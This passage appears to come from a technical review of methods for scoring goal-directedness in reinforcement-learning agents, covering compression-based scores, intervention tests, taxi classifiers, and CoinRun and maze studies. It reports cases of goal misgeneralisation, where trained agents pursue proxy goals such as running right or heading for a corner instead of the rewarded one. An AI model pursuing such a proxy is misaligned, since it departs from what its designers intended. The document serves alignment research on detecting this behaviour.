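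A good score for a hand-coded planner is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tester wrote a planner that resembles the one in the goal model. A harder test uses planners that pursue a known target with a systematic fault, such as a map with a missing door, a search limited to five steps ahead, or a rule against turning left. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes cause errors in methods that assume noisy rationality. The tester can see whether the score drops or whether the program fits a reward that makes the fault look deliberate.

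Their paper also suggests a way to recognise an invented reward by checking regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible result. Under a reward that copies the policy, regret is zero in every state because everything the agent does is optimal. If the tester built an agent with a known fault and the fitted reward shows no regret, the program has fitted the fault as part of the goal.

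More data won't solve the reversal problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh, who showed that watching an optimal agent in environments with every possible set of dynamics can determine its reward, apart from rescaling and shifting. But an observer who doesn't assume the agent is optimal can't tell the cheese-loving mouse from its perverse twin, because the two behave the same way in every environment.

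### Changing what the moves do

However, if the observer assumes a competent planner, changing the environment is the best available test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) supports this test by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper's counterexample is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

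Kenton and colleagues criticise the compression score of Orseau and colleagues because it depends only on what a system actually does. The score may therefore wrongly classify the rock as an agent, as it does the walker in the corridor. They also object that a policy with a single yes-or-no decision is already too short to compress. The causal definition can still apply to such a policy, because even a simple policy may change when the environment does.

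The paper illustrates the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its intended direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. It gets the cheese with probability 0.70 if it tries to go right and 0.30 if it tries to go left.

A tester can move the cheese or change the ice. If the cheese is now on the right with probability 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should try to go left. The figures also swap if the ice lets the mouse end up where it intended only a quarter of the time, and the mouse should then try to go left even though the cheese is still on the right. A mouse that merely goes towards cheese would pass the first test and fail the second.

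The predictions for gridworld agents differ in the same way:

| Agent | When the target moves | When the controls swap left and right |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses right | Ignores the target | Moves left regardless of the target |
| Reflex that steps towards a visible target | Follows it | Moves away from it |
| Planner with an updated map | Follows it | Still reaches it |
| Planner that doesn't know about the swap | Follows it if it can see it | Moves away from it |
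| Trained policy, frozen | Follows it if training taught it to | Usually moves away from it |
| Policy retrained after the change | Usually follows it | Usually reaches it |

In the corridor, the controls test gives a clearer result than moving the balloon did. Suppose the tester leaves the balloons where they were in the first run but swaps the left and right controls. The walker still presses right, so it now moves left, away from the balloon it had approached and towards the three it had left behind. Whichever of the four balloons is taken as the goal, half of the walker's 40 moves are best moves and half are mistakes, so no single goal fits both runs. The goal model takes 51.3 nats and the device model 9.4. With only two moves, the figures are 29.4 and 3.7, so avoiding a balloon no longer works as an explanation of the walker's behaviour either.

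The controls test also exposes the fitted reward for the right-hand end, since the walker no longer goes there. It doesn't always expose the idle agent. If the "stay" action still works after the swap, an agent that always stays will remain on its square, just as an agent that wanted to be there would. The tester has to change that action too, for example by making it push the agent one square to the right. An agent that wants to be on its original square will then look for another way to remain there or come back.

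A planner built to reach the target fails the controls test if its map is out of date, so failing the test does not prove that an agent lacks a goal. Kenton and colleagues require that the system can find out about the change, perhaps through repeated trials. The tester should either give the agent the new rules or let it practise, and record which.

Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy generally fails this requirement, and so is not an agent under their definition, because it can no longer adapt. The training process does count as an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Applied strictly, the definition would exclude many policies that competently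 seek their target under the controls they learned. For testing scores, it is more useful to examine the frozen policy and the training process separately, by first changing the environment for the frozen policy and then retraining it.

The main drawback of these tests is that they need interventions. A recording of the walker's first run can't show what it would have done with the balloon on the other side or with different controls. Kenton and colleagues measure a changed decision rule by observing many games after learning has settled, so each change may need a new batch of runs. This is easy in a gridworld but may be impossible for a system that someone else operates. MEG already needs some access to the environment, because the program has to run other policies there, but the tester doesn't have to run the agent itself under changed rules.

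MacDermott and colleagues raise two further objections to the causal definition. It requires the tester to label some variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules that govern the others, and the answer can change with the labels even when the underlying model is the same. It also classifies systems only as agents or non-agents, without measuring degree. They accept that their own score, MEG, depends on the situations the agent encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently in the starting square and so spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG under interventions but leave this for later work.

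The corridor calculation already combines the two approaches in a simple way, by adding code lengths across runs with different balloons or controls. The result is still in bits, like any compression score, but a goal scores well only if it predicts the agent's moves under all the conditions. The tester should choose the conditions in advance and report the score for each one, because a long run under the original conditions could otherwise hide a short failure under new ones.

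Someone who has only recordings can compare runs in which the target was in different places. That is enough to expose a walker that always goes right. Recordings in which the controls changed are much rarer, so an agent that reflexively steps towards whatever target it sees would usually go undetected.

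## Agents trained on a known reward in a small environment

Training leaves patterns in an agent's policy that are unrelated to its goal, such as what it does in states it never visited. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tested a goal-directedness score on agents that had learned to drive a simulated taxi. Their score is a classifier's odds that a policy came from one of three sources rather than another: training on a sparse random reward, training on a dense random reward, or no training. They use sparsity, meaning that only a few states carry a reward, as a proxy for the simplicity of the goal.

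Xu and Rivera used these odds to score trained agents, which Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues did not do in their published experiments. The odds are not a code length, but most of the problems Xu and Rivera encountered could also affect a code-length score.

### The taxi and the classifiers

Taxi is a standard test environment in OpenAI's Gym library. A taxi drives around a 5 by 5 grid with a few inner walls, picks up a passenger at one of four stops and takes the passenger to another. There are 25 squares, 5 passenger locations (the four stops and the taxi) and 4 destinations, which makes 500 states. The six actions are the four moves, "pick up" and "drop off". A delivery earns 20 points, an illegal pick-up or drop-off loses 10, and any other step loses 1.

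Xu and Rivera trained 50 agents on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, for 10,000 episodes each. A dense reward assigned every state a random number between −1 and 1. A sparse reward assigned such numbers to only five states (1 percent) and values close to zero to the rest. The agents used Q-learning, which builds a table (the Q-table) estimating the future reward of each action in each state. The finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

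Xu and Rivera then trained graph neural networks, which pass information between connected states, to tell sparse from dense agents. They gave the networks only the policies, because the numbers in the Q-tables tended to be smaller for sparse agents and the networks could have used that difference to classify them. An ensemble of 40 classifiers rated the test agents. With enough training, a classifier could reach a test loss below 0.2, but they accepted any classifier with a loss below 0.6 into the ensemble. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so some of the classifiers may have been little better than guessing.

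Other classifiers compared dense agents with random tables, which assign an arbitrary action to each state. Dense agents are the more goal-directed class in this comparison, but the less goal-directed class when compared with sparse agents.

### How the classifiers rated the test agents

Xu and Rivera show the ratings only in graphs, so the table gives them in words.

| Test agent | Rating |
|---|---|
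| Trained on the real taxi reward | Dense, not sparse |
| The same, with tree search added | About the same, less confidently |
| The same, altered to stand still less | Strongly dense, more so than the original |
| The same, with 70 to 80 actions scrambled | About as goal-directed as the original |
| The same, with every action swapped for a partner | Unchanged |

The first rating is odd because the real reward is very sparse. Apart from the penalties, it gives points only for a delivery, which can happen in four of the 500 states. Xu and Rivera suggest that the difference is how often an agent can collect a reward. A taxi earns its 20 points once and the episode ends, whereas an agent with a random reward on a few states can collect it repeatedly by moving in a loop. That explains why taxi agents don't look like agents with a sparse reward, but not why they look like agents with a dense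 one, since those can also collect repeatedly. Both of the classifier's options described the taxi agents badly, which was also the problem with the score of Orseau and colleagues on the random path.

An earlier write-up of the project, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, supports the explanation about collecting only once. Its sparse rewards were on terminal states, where an episode ends, and its classifiers rated taxi agents as sparse for up to about 10,000 episodes of training. The rating also depends on how sparse the sparse rewards are. When Xu and Rivera put rewards on a tenth of the states instead of a hundredth, all the test agents moved considerably closer to the sparse end.

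Tree search tries out sequences of actions before choosing one. Xu and Rivera expected it to raise the goal-directedness score, because researchers often cite it as an example of what a goal-directed system might do internally. But these agents ran the search on top of a trained Q-table. If the table was close to optimal, the search could improve few of the agents' actions, so a score based on behaviour should hardly change.

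### A classifier that may have counted standing still

Xu and Rivera meant the scrambled agents to be incoherent in the sense proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. He calls a policy coherent if one can assign values to states, with no reward along the way, so that the policy always moves to the highest-valued state it can reach. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions so that the agent got stuck in loops and no such assignment was possible. The rating should have fallen, but it stayed roughly the same.

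Xu and Rivera then changed every action the agent took, swapping north with south, east with west, and "pick up" with "drop off". The new agent drives away from its passenger, yet its rating did not change. It mostly stays put in the same states as the original, because "pick up" and "drop off" both do nothing in most states. They concluded that the classifiers were not measuring Wentworth's kind of coherence and may have measured how often a policy stays put.

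Other results fit this explanation. The rating did change when the researchers altered agents to stand still less, and the altered agents looked even more like products of training on a dense reward. This surprised the researchers, who had expected good agents to stay in high-reward states. In a separate experiment, they generated 10,000 small decision processes with 10 states and 4 actions, and the best single predictor of whether a policy was optimal or random was whether it stayed in the same state. The project's first write-up, *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, had already listed this among the predictive features.

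The clue is especially strong in Taxi. About 54 percent of all state-action pairs leave the state unchanged, including moves into walls and useless pick-ups and drop-offs, so a random table stands still in about 270 of the 500 states. A good agent has no reason to stand still in any state it visits, because its policy has no memory and so it would stay there forever. A classifier can separate the two by counting the states where the taxi stands still, without any information about where it is going.

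The counting explanation is still unproven. The classifiers that compared sparse with dense agents gave ordinary taxi agents ratings near zero, so if the same classifiers rated the scrambled copies, those ratings could not have been much lower. The swap makes the agent stand still in new places. On the standard map, walls block the reversed move in more than a third of the states in which a perfect agent drives. A perfect agent picks up its passenger in 12 states and delivers in 4, and in those 16 states the swapped action does nothing. A classifier that only counted should therefore have given the scrambled copies lower ratings, unless its ratings were already near the minimum.

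Xu and Rivera also considered whether Wentworth's definition was the wrong standard. They measured how far each entry in a taxi agent's Q-table differed from the discounted best value in the next state. Under his definition, this difference should be close to zero for a well-trained agent, but it grew during training. The difference should grow in Taxi whether or not the agent is coherent, because in a correct Q-table it equals the immediate reward, which is −1 for the four moves and almost always −10 for the other two actions. If the table starts at zero, the average size of the difference should rise from 0 to about 4 as the table becomes accurate.

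### Goal-directedness or amount of training

Xu and Rivera worried that their classifiers might measure how much training a policy had received, so they used tree search to produce half of the sparse and dense policies in the classifiers' training data. They also rated taxi agents trained for widely varying numbers of episodes, with medians of about 200 in one batch and 20,000 in another. The ratings stayed near zero throughout, which they took as a sign that classifiers trained on briefly trained agents would generalise to agents trained for longer. However, a classifier that gives every taxi agent the lowest rating would pass the same test.

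In the earlier write-up, the amount of training did affect the ratings. The sparse and dense agents there had trained for 1,000 episodes, and taxi agents' ratings began to decline after more than 10,000. That write-up reported that the ratings matched intuition, including those of the scrambled copies. Xu and Rivera call the later taxi results inconclusive and put them in an appendix. That seems right, since the two versions of the experiment gave conflicting results for both the ordinary agents and the scrambled ones.

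The comparison between dense agents and random tables raises a related doubt. For one set of ratings, Xu and Rivera trained the taxi agents for only ten episodes, to avoid numerical problems, and the agents were still rated strongly dense. Ten episodes are probably too few to learn the routes, but they are enough for an agent to learn in many states that a useless pick-up loses ten times as much reward as a move, so it already stands still less often than a random table does.

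Training can affect a code-length score in a similar way, because it usually makes behaviour more regular. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) tracked agents with recurrent networks, which have memory, and found that the entropy of their policies fell during training. When entropy is lower, any good model of the agent can save more code length, whether or not the model includes a goal. The cross-entropy between the agents' actions and a greedy baseline also rose during training. Cross-entropy is an average code length, so a tester who used such a baseline as the goal model might see the score fall while the agents improved.

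The exploration schedule alone can raise the goal-directedness score of moves recorded during training, even if the agent learns nothing. Xu and Rivera's agents began by choosing every action at random, and the random fraction fell to 1 percent over the first half of training. Suppose an agent with six actions prefers the best one from the start and never changes its preferences. A model that expects the best action saves nothing at first, 0.64 bits per decision when half the actions are random, and 2.50 bits when only 1 percent are.

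### Checkpoints

To separate the effect of learning from that of the exploration schedule, the tester should save copies of the agent throughout training, turn exploration off, and score each copy from the same starting states. If the compression saving keeps rising while the agent's reward stays flat, the score may be measuring how long the agent has trained.

The untrained copy needs particular care because it may follow one of the degenerate policies that a fitted reward can explain well. If its Q-table starts with zeros, every state has a tie, and many programs break ties by taking the first action on the list. In Taxi that action is south, so the agent always chooses south.

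A better comparison is a second agent trained for as many episodes with the same settings, but with a reward of random noise that doesn't depend on what it does. If it scores as high as the taxi agent, the score responds to training in general. A goal model should predict the noise-trained agent no better than an arbitrary table of actions.

### Scrambled copies

For a code-length score with a known goal, the effect of scrambling is easy to predict. A perfect agent with one best action at each step saves log2(6) = 2.58 bits per decision. If the tester scrambles 75 of the 500 actions and samples all states equally, 15 percent of the decisions are mistakes. The saving is then

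log2(6) − [H(0.15) + 0.15 × log2(5)] = 1.63 bits

where H(0.15) = 0.61 bits is the cost of recording which decisions are mistakes. The last term records which of the five wrong actions the agent took.

The fall should be larger on complete runs. A delivery of 13 moves has only a 12 percent chance of avoiding every scrambled state, and an agent that gets stuck does not recover during the run. If it paces between two squares, at least half its moves are mistakes. When exactly half are mistakes, the saving is 0.42 bits per decision. After a few steps, a table of actions predicts the pacing almost perfectly, so the saving over a table should become negative.

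A fitted reward can defeat this control, because a reward on the two squares would make the loop optimal and raise the score again, as with the pacing agents in open gridworlds. The tester should therefore fit one reward to runs from many starting states and subtract the bits needed to specify it. Specifying the four states in which a delivery is rewarded takes 31 bits. Two perfect deliveries of 13 moves each save more than that, even if two actions tie at every step. Fitting a scrambled agent with many different loops takes a longer list of rewarded states, and therefore more bits.

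### Copies matched for standing still

A matched copy stays still exactly where the original does, but moves to a different place when the original moves. Swapping partner actions doesn't produce such a copy in Taxi, because walls block many of the reversed moves and the agent can no longer pick up or deliver its passenger. The tester can instead leave the 16 pick-up and delivery actions unchanged, keep the copy still wherever the original stays still, and replace every other move with a different one that no wall blocks, where there is one.

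Plain gridworlds have the same problem. In those of *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), a move into the boundary or an obstacle leaves the agent where it is. On an open n by n board, a random table therefore keeps the agent in place on an average of one square in n. On an 8 by 8 board, that is 8 of the 64 squares, enough for a classifier to use as a clue.

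A score that tracks the goal should fall sharply for a matched copy, though not always to zero. For example, the fully swapped version of a perfect taxi agent never delivers anyone and soon gets stuck pressing against a wall, but in nearly every run it loses only 1 point per step. A random agent loses about 4 per step, since a third of its actions are pick-ups and drop-offs that nearly always lose 10 points. Known-reward MEG depends on the average reward, so the swapped agent would score up to about 0.4 bits per decision for avoiding these penalties. A matched copy that drives around without delivering anyone would get a similar score. Removing the penalty for illegal actions before training would give a cleaner control.

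If a score passes with scrambled and matched copies, the tester can go on to change the environment, for example by swapping the controls.

### Later tests of trained agents

In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) later scored agents differently, measuring how much value they lost by not taking the best action in Taxi and a cliff-walking task. The agents learned with a neural network instead of a Q-table, and the environment replaced 10 percent of their actions with random ones during training but not during testing. In Taxi, the difference between the value lost in testing and in training averaged 35.3 over five runs, with a spread of 22.9. With a penalty on large network weights, the average fell to 15.1 and the spread to 5.7.

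Qian and colleagues compute this loss from the true reward, so the measure doesn't attribute a goal to the agent. An agent that skilfully pursued something else would look irrational. Both the loss and the reward are still worth reporting next to a code-length score. The spread also shows why one trained agent per condition is too few. If the spread is a standard deviation, the fall from 35.3 to 15.1 is only about twice its standard error.

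The largest of these tests is in Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, some with colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

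To test whether a single score per object could summarise an agent's choices, with higher-scoring objects winning more often, scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs. They correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the rest. This accuracy gives a rough code length. Recording an agent's 276 pairwise preferences takes 276 bits if either object is equally likely to be preferred. A ranking of the 24 objects takes 79 bits, and correcting it in 10.3 percent of the pairs takes another 132, so the ranking saves about 65 bits per agent.

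A saving of this size shows that the preferences are consistent, but an agent doesn't need a goal to have consistent preferences. An agent that reflexively steps towards whichever object stands out more in the image would also produce a stable ranking. Brown and Young found that some features attract agents more than others, with shape generally mattering more than colour. The calculation also covers only the final choices, not the moves that led to them, so it doesn't test a goal model of the agent's route.

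Brown and Young's result about training history matters more for known-objective tests. Agents trained on two objects in turn still valued features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them. A model that used the goals from both stages predicted the agents' choices better than one that used only the last goal. They trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so the size of the effect for any particular sequence is uncertain. But such an agent may score low against its latest reward alone because it is still partly pursuing the earlier one.

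## Agents trained in procedurally generated games

Brown and Young generated a new maze for each episode, so their agents couldn't succeed by repeating a single route. Procgen, OpenAI's collection of 16 arcade-style games, varies much more than the layout of walls. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes how a program lays out each level, picks its artwork, and decides where and when objects appear. The games are deterministic, so an agent trained on a few fixed levels could memorise a sequence of button presses for each one, but those sequences would be useless on a new level.

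Varied levels help a compression score separate goals from memorised routes. A route of 40 moves with four choices at each takes 80 bits to record, so routes through 1,000 levels take 80,000 bits, whereas a goal that predicts them all needs stating only once. However, a short reflex such as "run right and jump at obstacles" also needs stating only once, so procedural generation does not help rule out that the agent is following one.

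### Approximating the planner

A program can compute the best move from every square in a small gridworld, but finding the best move is much harder in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent has 15 actions at every step, so a search ten steps ahead has to compare up to 15^10 (about 577 billion) sequences.

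The tester has to approximate the goal model, and the quality of the approximation affects the score. On average,

code length under the goal model = entropy of the agent's policy + mismatch between policy and model

The mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the model gives every action the same probability as the agent does. A large divergence, and therefore a low score, can mean either that the agent isn't pursuing the goal or that it is, but the model is bad at working out how to pursue it.

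One approximation is to train a second network on the goal in question and use its action probabilities as the predictions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) mention a version of this idea in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but consider it intractable to compute in practice. If the second network trains on levels where the coin is always on the right, it may learn to go right and ignore the coin. The "get the coin" model would then predict the actions of an agent that isn't pursuing coins. To avoid this, the tester should train the second network on levels with coins in many places and check that it collects them.

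MacDermott and colleagues suggest using sampling to estimate the values needed for MEG when exact computation is too slow. They warn that the result is only an approximate lower bound on goal-directedness, so a low score is weak evidence that the agent has no goal.

A perfect planner could also be the wrong standard. Langosco and colleagues' agents have no memory and see only the current image, so they can't head for a coin that is out of view. A planner with the full map would turn towards it anyway, and the score would count the agent's failure to do the same as evidence that it isn't pursuing the coin. The tester can avoid this by comparing goals only on decisions where the coin is visible.

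### A coin that was always on the right

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

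In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specified. The training reward is therefore not a reliable guide to which goal the agent learned. Going for the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in training, so the agent could have learned either. A tester who assumed the goal was to get the coin would count a higher score for the right-hand end as an error, even when it was correct.

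In a further test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agents reached the wall, they went through it and kept going right. This suggests that they were moving right rather than heading for the wall, so "reach the right-hand end" may be the wrong description too.

PPO also trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic gave its highest values to positions touching the wall, before the agent had passed through. Across 950 images, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Because the critic comes with the agent, a tester could use it as a planner with little extra computation, but here it would have wrongly predicted every time that the agent stays at the wall.

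Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

- An agent that always found its cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, in 89 percent of 102 cases, leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests had trained with twice as many chests as keys. With twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

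Encoding 102 choices between the gem and the line takes 102 bits if both objects are equally likely, and about 51 if the gem has a probability of 0.89. The hypothesis "go to yellow things" therefore saves about half a bit per choice. In contrast, shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. The results are compatible because the objects and training differed, but they show that a trained agent's goal is hard to guess from its reward.

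### How many moved coins it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in a fraction of the training levels. Moving it in 2 percent of them greatly improved the agents' behaviour on the test levels, and moving it more often helped further. To estimate how often an agent would hit the coin by accident, they measured how often it would touch an invisible one. Agents that had never seen a moved coin in training missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one. These agents therefore do not ignore the coin entirely, and a good score should reflect a small preference for it.

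The 2 percent figure isn't a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three new gridworlds modelled on these games for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal, such as going to the corner, and still fall short on the true one. With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the levels in two gridworlds and about 1 percent in the third.

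They also prove that rare distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose total reward in each level runs from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so it loses at most α on average. If training stops within α of the best possible average reward, it may produce such an agent. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

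Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train more on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In the gridworld with cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing. The most capable version, which relied on a graph algorithm that solves each level exactly, worked in all three gridworlds at every positive fraction they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

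These experiments are useful for testing scores because they can produce agents with the same network and the same reward but different goals. The tester can train a series of agents, each on a larger number of distinguishing levels than the last. On new distinguishing levels, the saving for the true goal should rise along the series while the saving for the proxy falls. The graph algorithm also finds the best moves, so the planner can be exact.

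### Agents with more than one goal

An agent can also pursue different goals in different levels. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which was trained with the cheese always somewhere in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes that each had a "decision square", where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top right corner.

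Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was correct in 71.4 percent of mazes. A statistical model using three distances was correct in 82.4 percent of held-out mazes. It used the distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the path distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance helped predict the agent's choice even after allowing for path length, so the sight of nearby cheese seems to draw the agent towards it.

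Recording whether the agent reached the cheese takes 0.86 bits per maze using only the overall frequency, and about 0.67 bits using the model's predictions. Over 5,000 mazes, the predictions save more than 900 bits, far more than it should take to state a rule based on three distances. A goal model that allows only one goal per agent would miss this pattern and treat many of the agent's choices as mistakes.

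Mini and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity, which provides evidence about the agent's goals that doesn't depend on a behavioural score. They found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer, that track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. The move changed in only 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values by hand could often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze.

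One of their measures resembles a code length. For each square, they took the geometric mean of the agent's action probabilities along the direct path to that square. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel to mark the target square, and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of each average gives 0.63 and 0.52 bits per step. But the probabilities come from the agent's own policy, so they measure how readily the edits redirect the agent, not how well a goal predicts its actions.

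### Code lengths on generated paths

No published paper appears to have applied a compression-based score to agents trained in Procgen. Langosco and colleagues came closest by defining goal misgeneralisation with the score of Orseau and colleagues. Under their definition, an agent misgeneralises if its test reward is low but a mixture of goals predicts its paths better, on average, than a mixture of devices does. They tested the definition on paths generated by a program in a 20 by 20 gridworld, in an experiment that Orseau ran.

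| Path | Device model (nats) | Goal model (nats) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its training position | 20.8 | 5.7 | 21.8 |
| To the old position after the goal has moved | 30 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 69 | 72 | about −4 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | 28.9 |

The classifications were as intended, but the test was easy. The program that generated the misgeneralising path took the shortest route to a fixed square. Every accessible square was a candidate goal, so the model could fit that route wherever the intended goal was.

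The device figures also look very close to chance. If four moves are equally likely, 15 moves take 20.8 nats, 22 take 30.5 and 50 take 69.3. The random path was generated with a limit of 50 random steps. If the match is not a coincidence, the device model learned nothing useful about these paths. The experiment would then show that shortest routes are easier to predict than random moves, but it would not test whether the score distinguishes a goal from a reflex.

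Langosco and colleagues say their definition is of limited practical use in large environments because prior weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and the computation soon becomes intractable. Their Procgen results are counts of where agents went, and they describe the agents' goals only informally. They point out that other goals may fit as well.

### A scoring test for CoinRun

The remaining experiment is to score these agents with three models: "get the coin", "reach the right-hand end", and the goal-free rule "run right and jump". A simplified calculation shows what to expect.

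Suppose a run through a level takes 40 decisions among four moves. Each model assigns probability 0.9 to the move it predicts and divides the rest equally among the others. A correct prediction saves 1.85 bits compared with chance, and a wrong one loses 2.91. The reflex differs from the right-end planner on four decisions, two in each half of the run, such as when the planner waits for an enemy to pass. On training levels, the coin planner and the right-end planner always agree. When the coin has moved, they disagree on the last 20 decisions, because the coin planner would turn back. The table gives the savings in bits for three hypothetical agents, each of which follows one of these models exactly.

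| Agent | Coin, training levels | Right end, training levels | Reflex, training levels | Coin, moved | Right end, coin moved | Reflex, coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 73.9 | 73.9 | 54.9 | 73.9 | −21.2 | −30.7 |
| Seeks the right end | 73.9 | 73.9 | 54.9 | −21.2 | 73.9 | 54.9 |
| Runs right and jumps | 54.9 | 54.9 | 73.9 | −30.7 | 54.9 | 73.9 |

On training levels, the two goals have equal savings for every agent, so no amount of such data can separate them. For the agents that seek the coin or the right end, a single level with the coin moved separates the goals by 95 bits. Choosing one of three models takes only 1.6 bits, so counting those bits wouldn't change the result.

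If all three savings collapse when the coin moves, the agent may have lost its skill, it may be pursuing something that isn't on the list, or the planners may be worse at predicting moves in unfamiliar levels. The tester can check for a loss of skill by recording how often the agent dies or gets stuck, which Langosco and colleagues counted separately from goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents should resemble the second or third row of the table, but the published results don't show which. The paper describes the agents as competently pursuing the objective of moving right. It doesn't compare them with a short reflex, and a reflex that ran right would also have passed through the permeable wall. As with the walker in the corridor, the tester should include levels where the reflex fails, such as those where the agent has to wait, or go left to find a way up, before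 it can continue right. Each decision on which the right-end planner and the reflex disagree gives a 4.75-bit advantage to whichever predicts it correctly.

A planner that makes mistakes can reverse this comparison. If the approximate right-end planner picks the wrong move on 8 of the 40 decisions, its saving for the agent that seeks the right end falls from 73.9 to 35.9 bits. The reflex still saves 54.9 bits, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the agent has no goal. Five or more wrong predictions are enough to cause this error. Before using such a planner in CoinRun, the tester should measure how many bits it loses compared with exact planning in a gridworld that a graph algorithm can solve.

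### Fifteen buttons and two ways to press them

The calculation assumes four distinct moves, but Procgen agents choose among 15 actions, many of which do the same thing. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) studied eight games and found only 4 to 11 distinct actions in each. Between 32 and 66 percent of the agents' entropy came from choices between actions with identical effects.

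Equivalent buttons can inflate a saving measured against uniform chance. Suppose a game has four distinct effects and an agent picks among them at random, but always uses the same button for each. Encoding each decision takes 3.91 bits under uniform chance, but only 2 bits under a model that has learned which buttons the agent uses. Over 40 decisions the model saves 76 bits, more than the best figure in the table, though the agent has no preference about what happens. A second network trained as a planner could pick up the same button habit if its training resembled the agent's. The tester should merge equivalent buttons before scoring and, in the chance model, give each effect a probability proportional to the number of buttons that produce it, so that an agent pressing buttons at random still scores about zero.

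The tester also has to decide how the agent picks its actions. The agent can draw each action at random from its action probabilities, as it did in training, or always take the most probable one. Keshari tried both with the same networks, trained for only 8 million steps, on new levels of ordinary CoinRun, where the coin is in its usual place. The average return was 5.72 when the agents drew actions at random, 3.57 when they took the most probable one, and 3.28 for uniformly random play. The coin is worth 10 points, so these returns correspond to reaching it in about 57, 36 and 33 percent of runs.

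In Miner, another Procgen game, the agents scored about five times as much as random play when they sampled actions from the network's probabilities, but less than random play when they always took the most probable action. These are two different policies from the same network, and their goal-directedness scores could differ just as much. Sampling seems the better default because training adjusted the sampled policy.

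Random play reaches the coin in about a third of these levels, so reaching it is weak evidence that the coin is an agent's goal. The "run right and jump" rule may reach it more often, so it belongs among the simple policies the tester runs for comparison.

### Where the agent spends its time

Almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if they visit different states, as MacDermott and colleagues warn. Suppose two policies differ only in the starting square, where one enters a maze and the other enters an empty room. Both would take the only shortest route through the maze and wander at random in the room. Over 50 decisions with four possible moves each, the policy that enters the maze can score nearly 100 bits, and the other close to zero.

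Moving the coin in CoinRun creates the same problem because it also changes where the agent spends its time. In training levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, and the run ends when the agent reaches it. If the coin is elsewhere and the agent misses it, the agent may press against the end wall until time runs out.

Suppose this adds 200 decisions to the run of the agent that seeks the right end, and the agent presses right every time. Pressing right and waiting both keep it at the wall, so the right-end planner splits its 0.9 probability between them and saves 0.85 bits per decision. The reflex assigns the full 0.9 to pressing right and saves 1.85. The right-end planner was 19 bits ahead when the agent reached the wall, but after the 200 extra decisions the reflex leads by 181. The agent hasn't changed, and those decisions contain almost no information about how it would deal with an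 obstacle.

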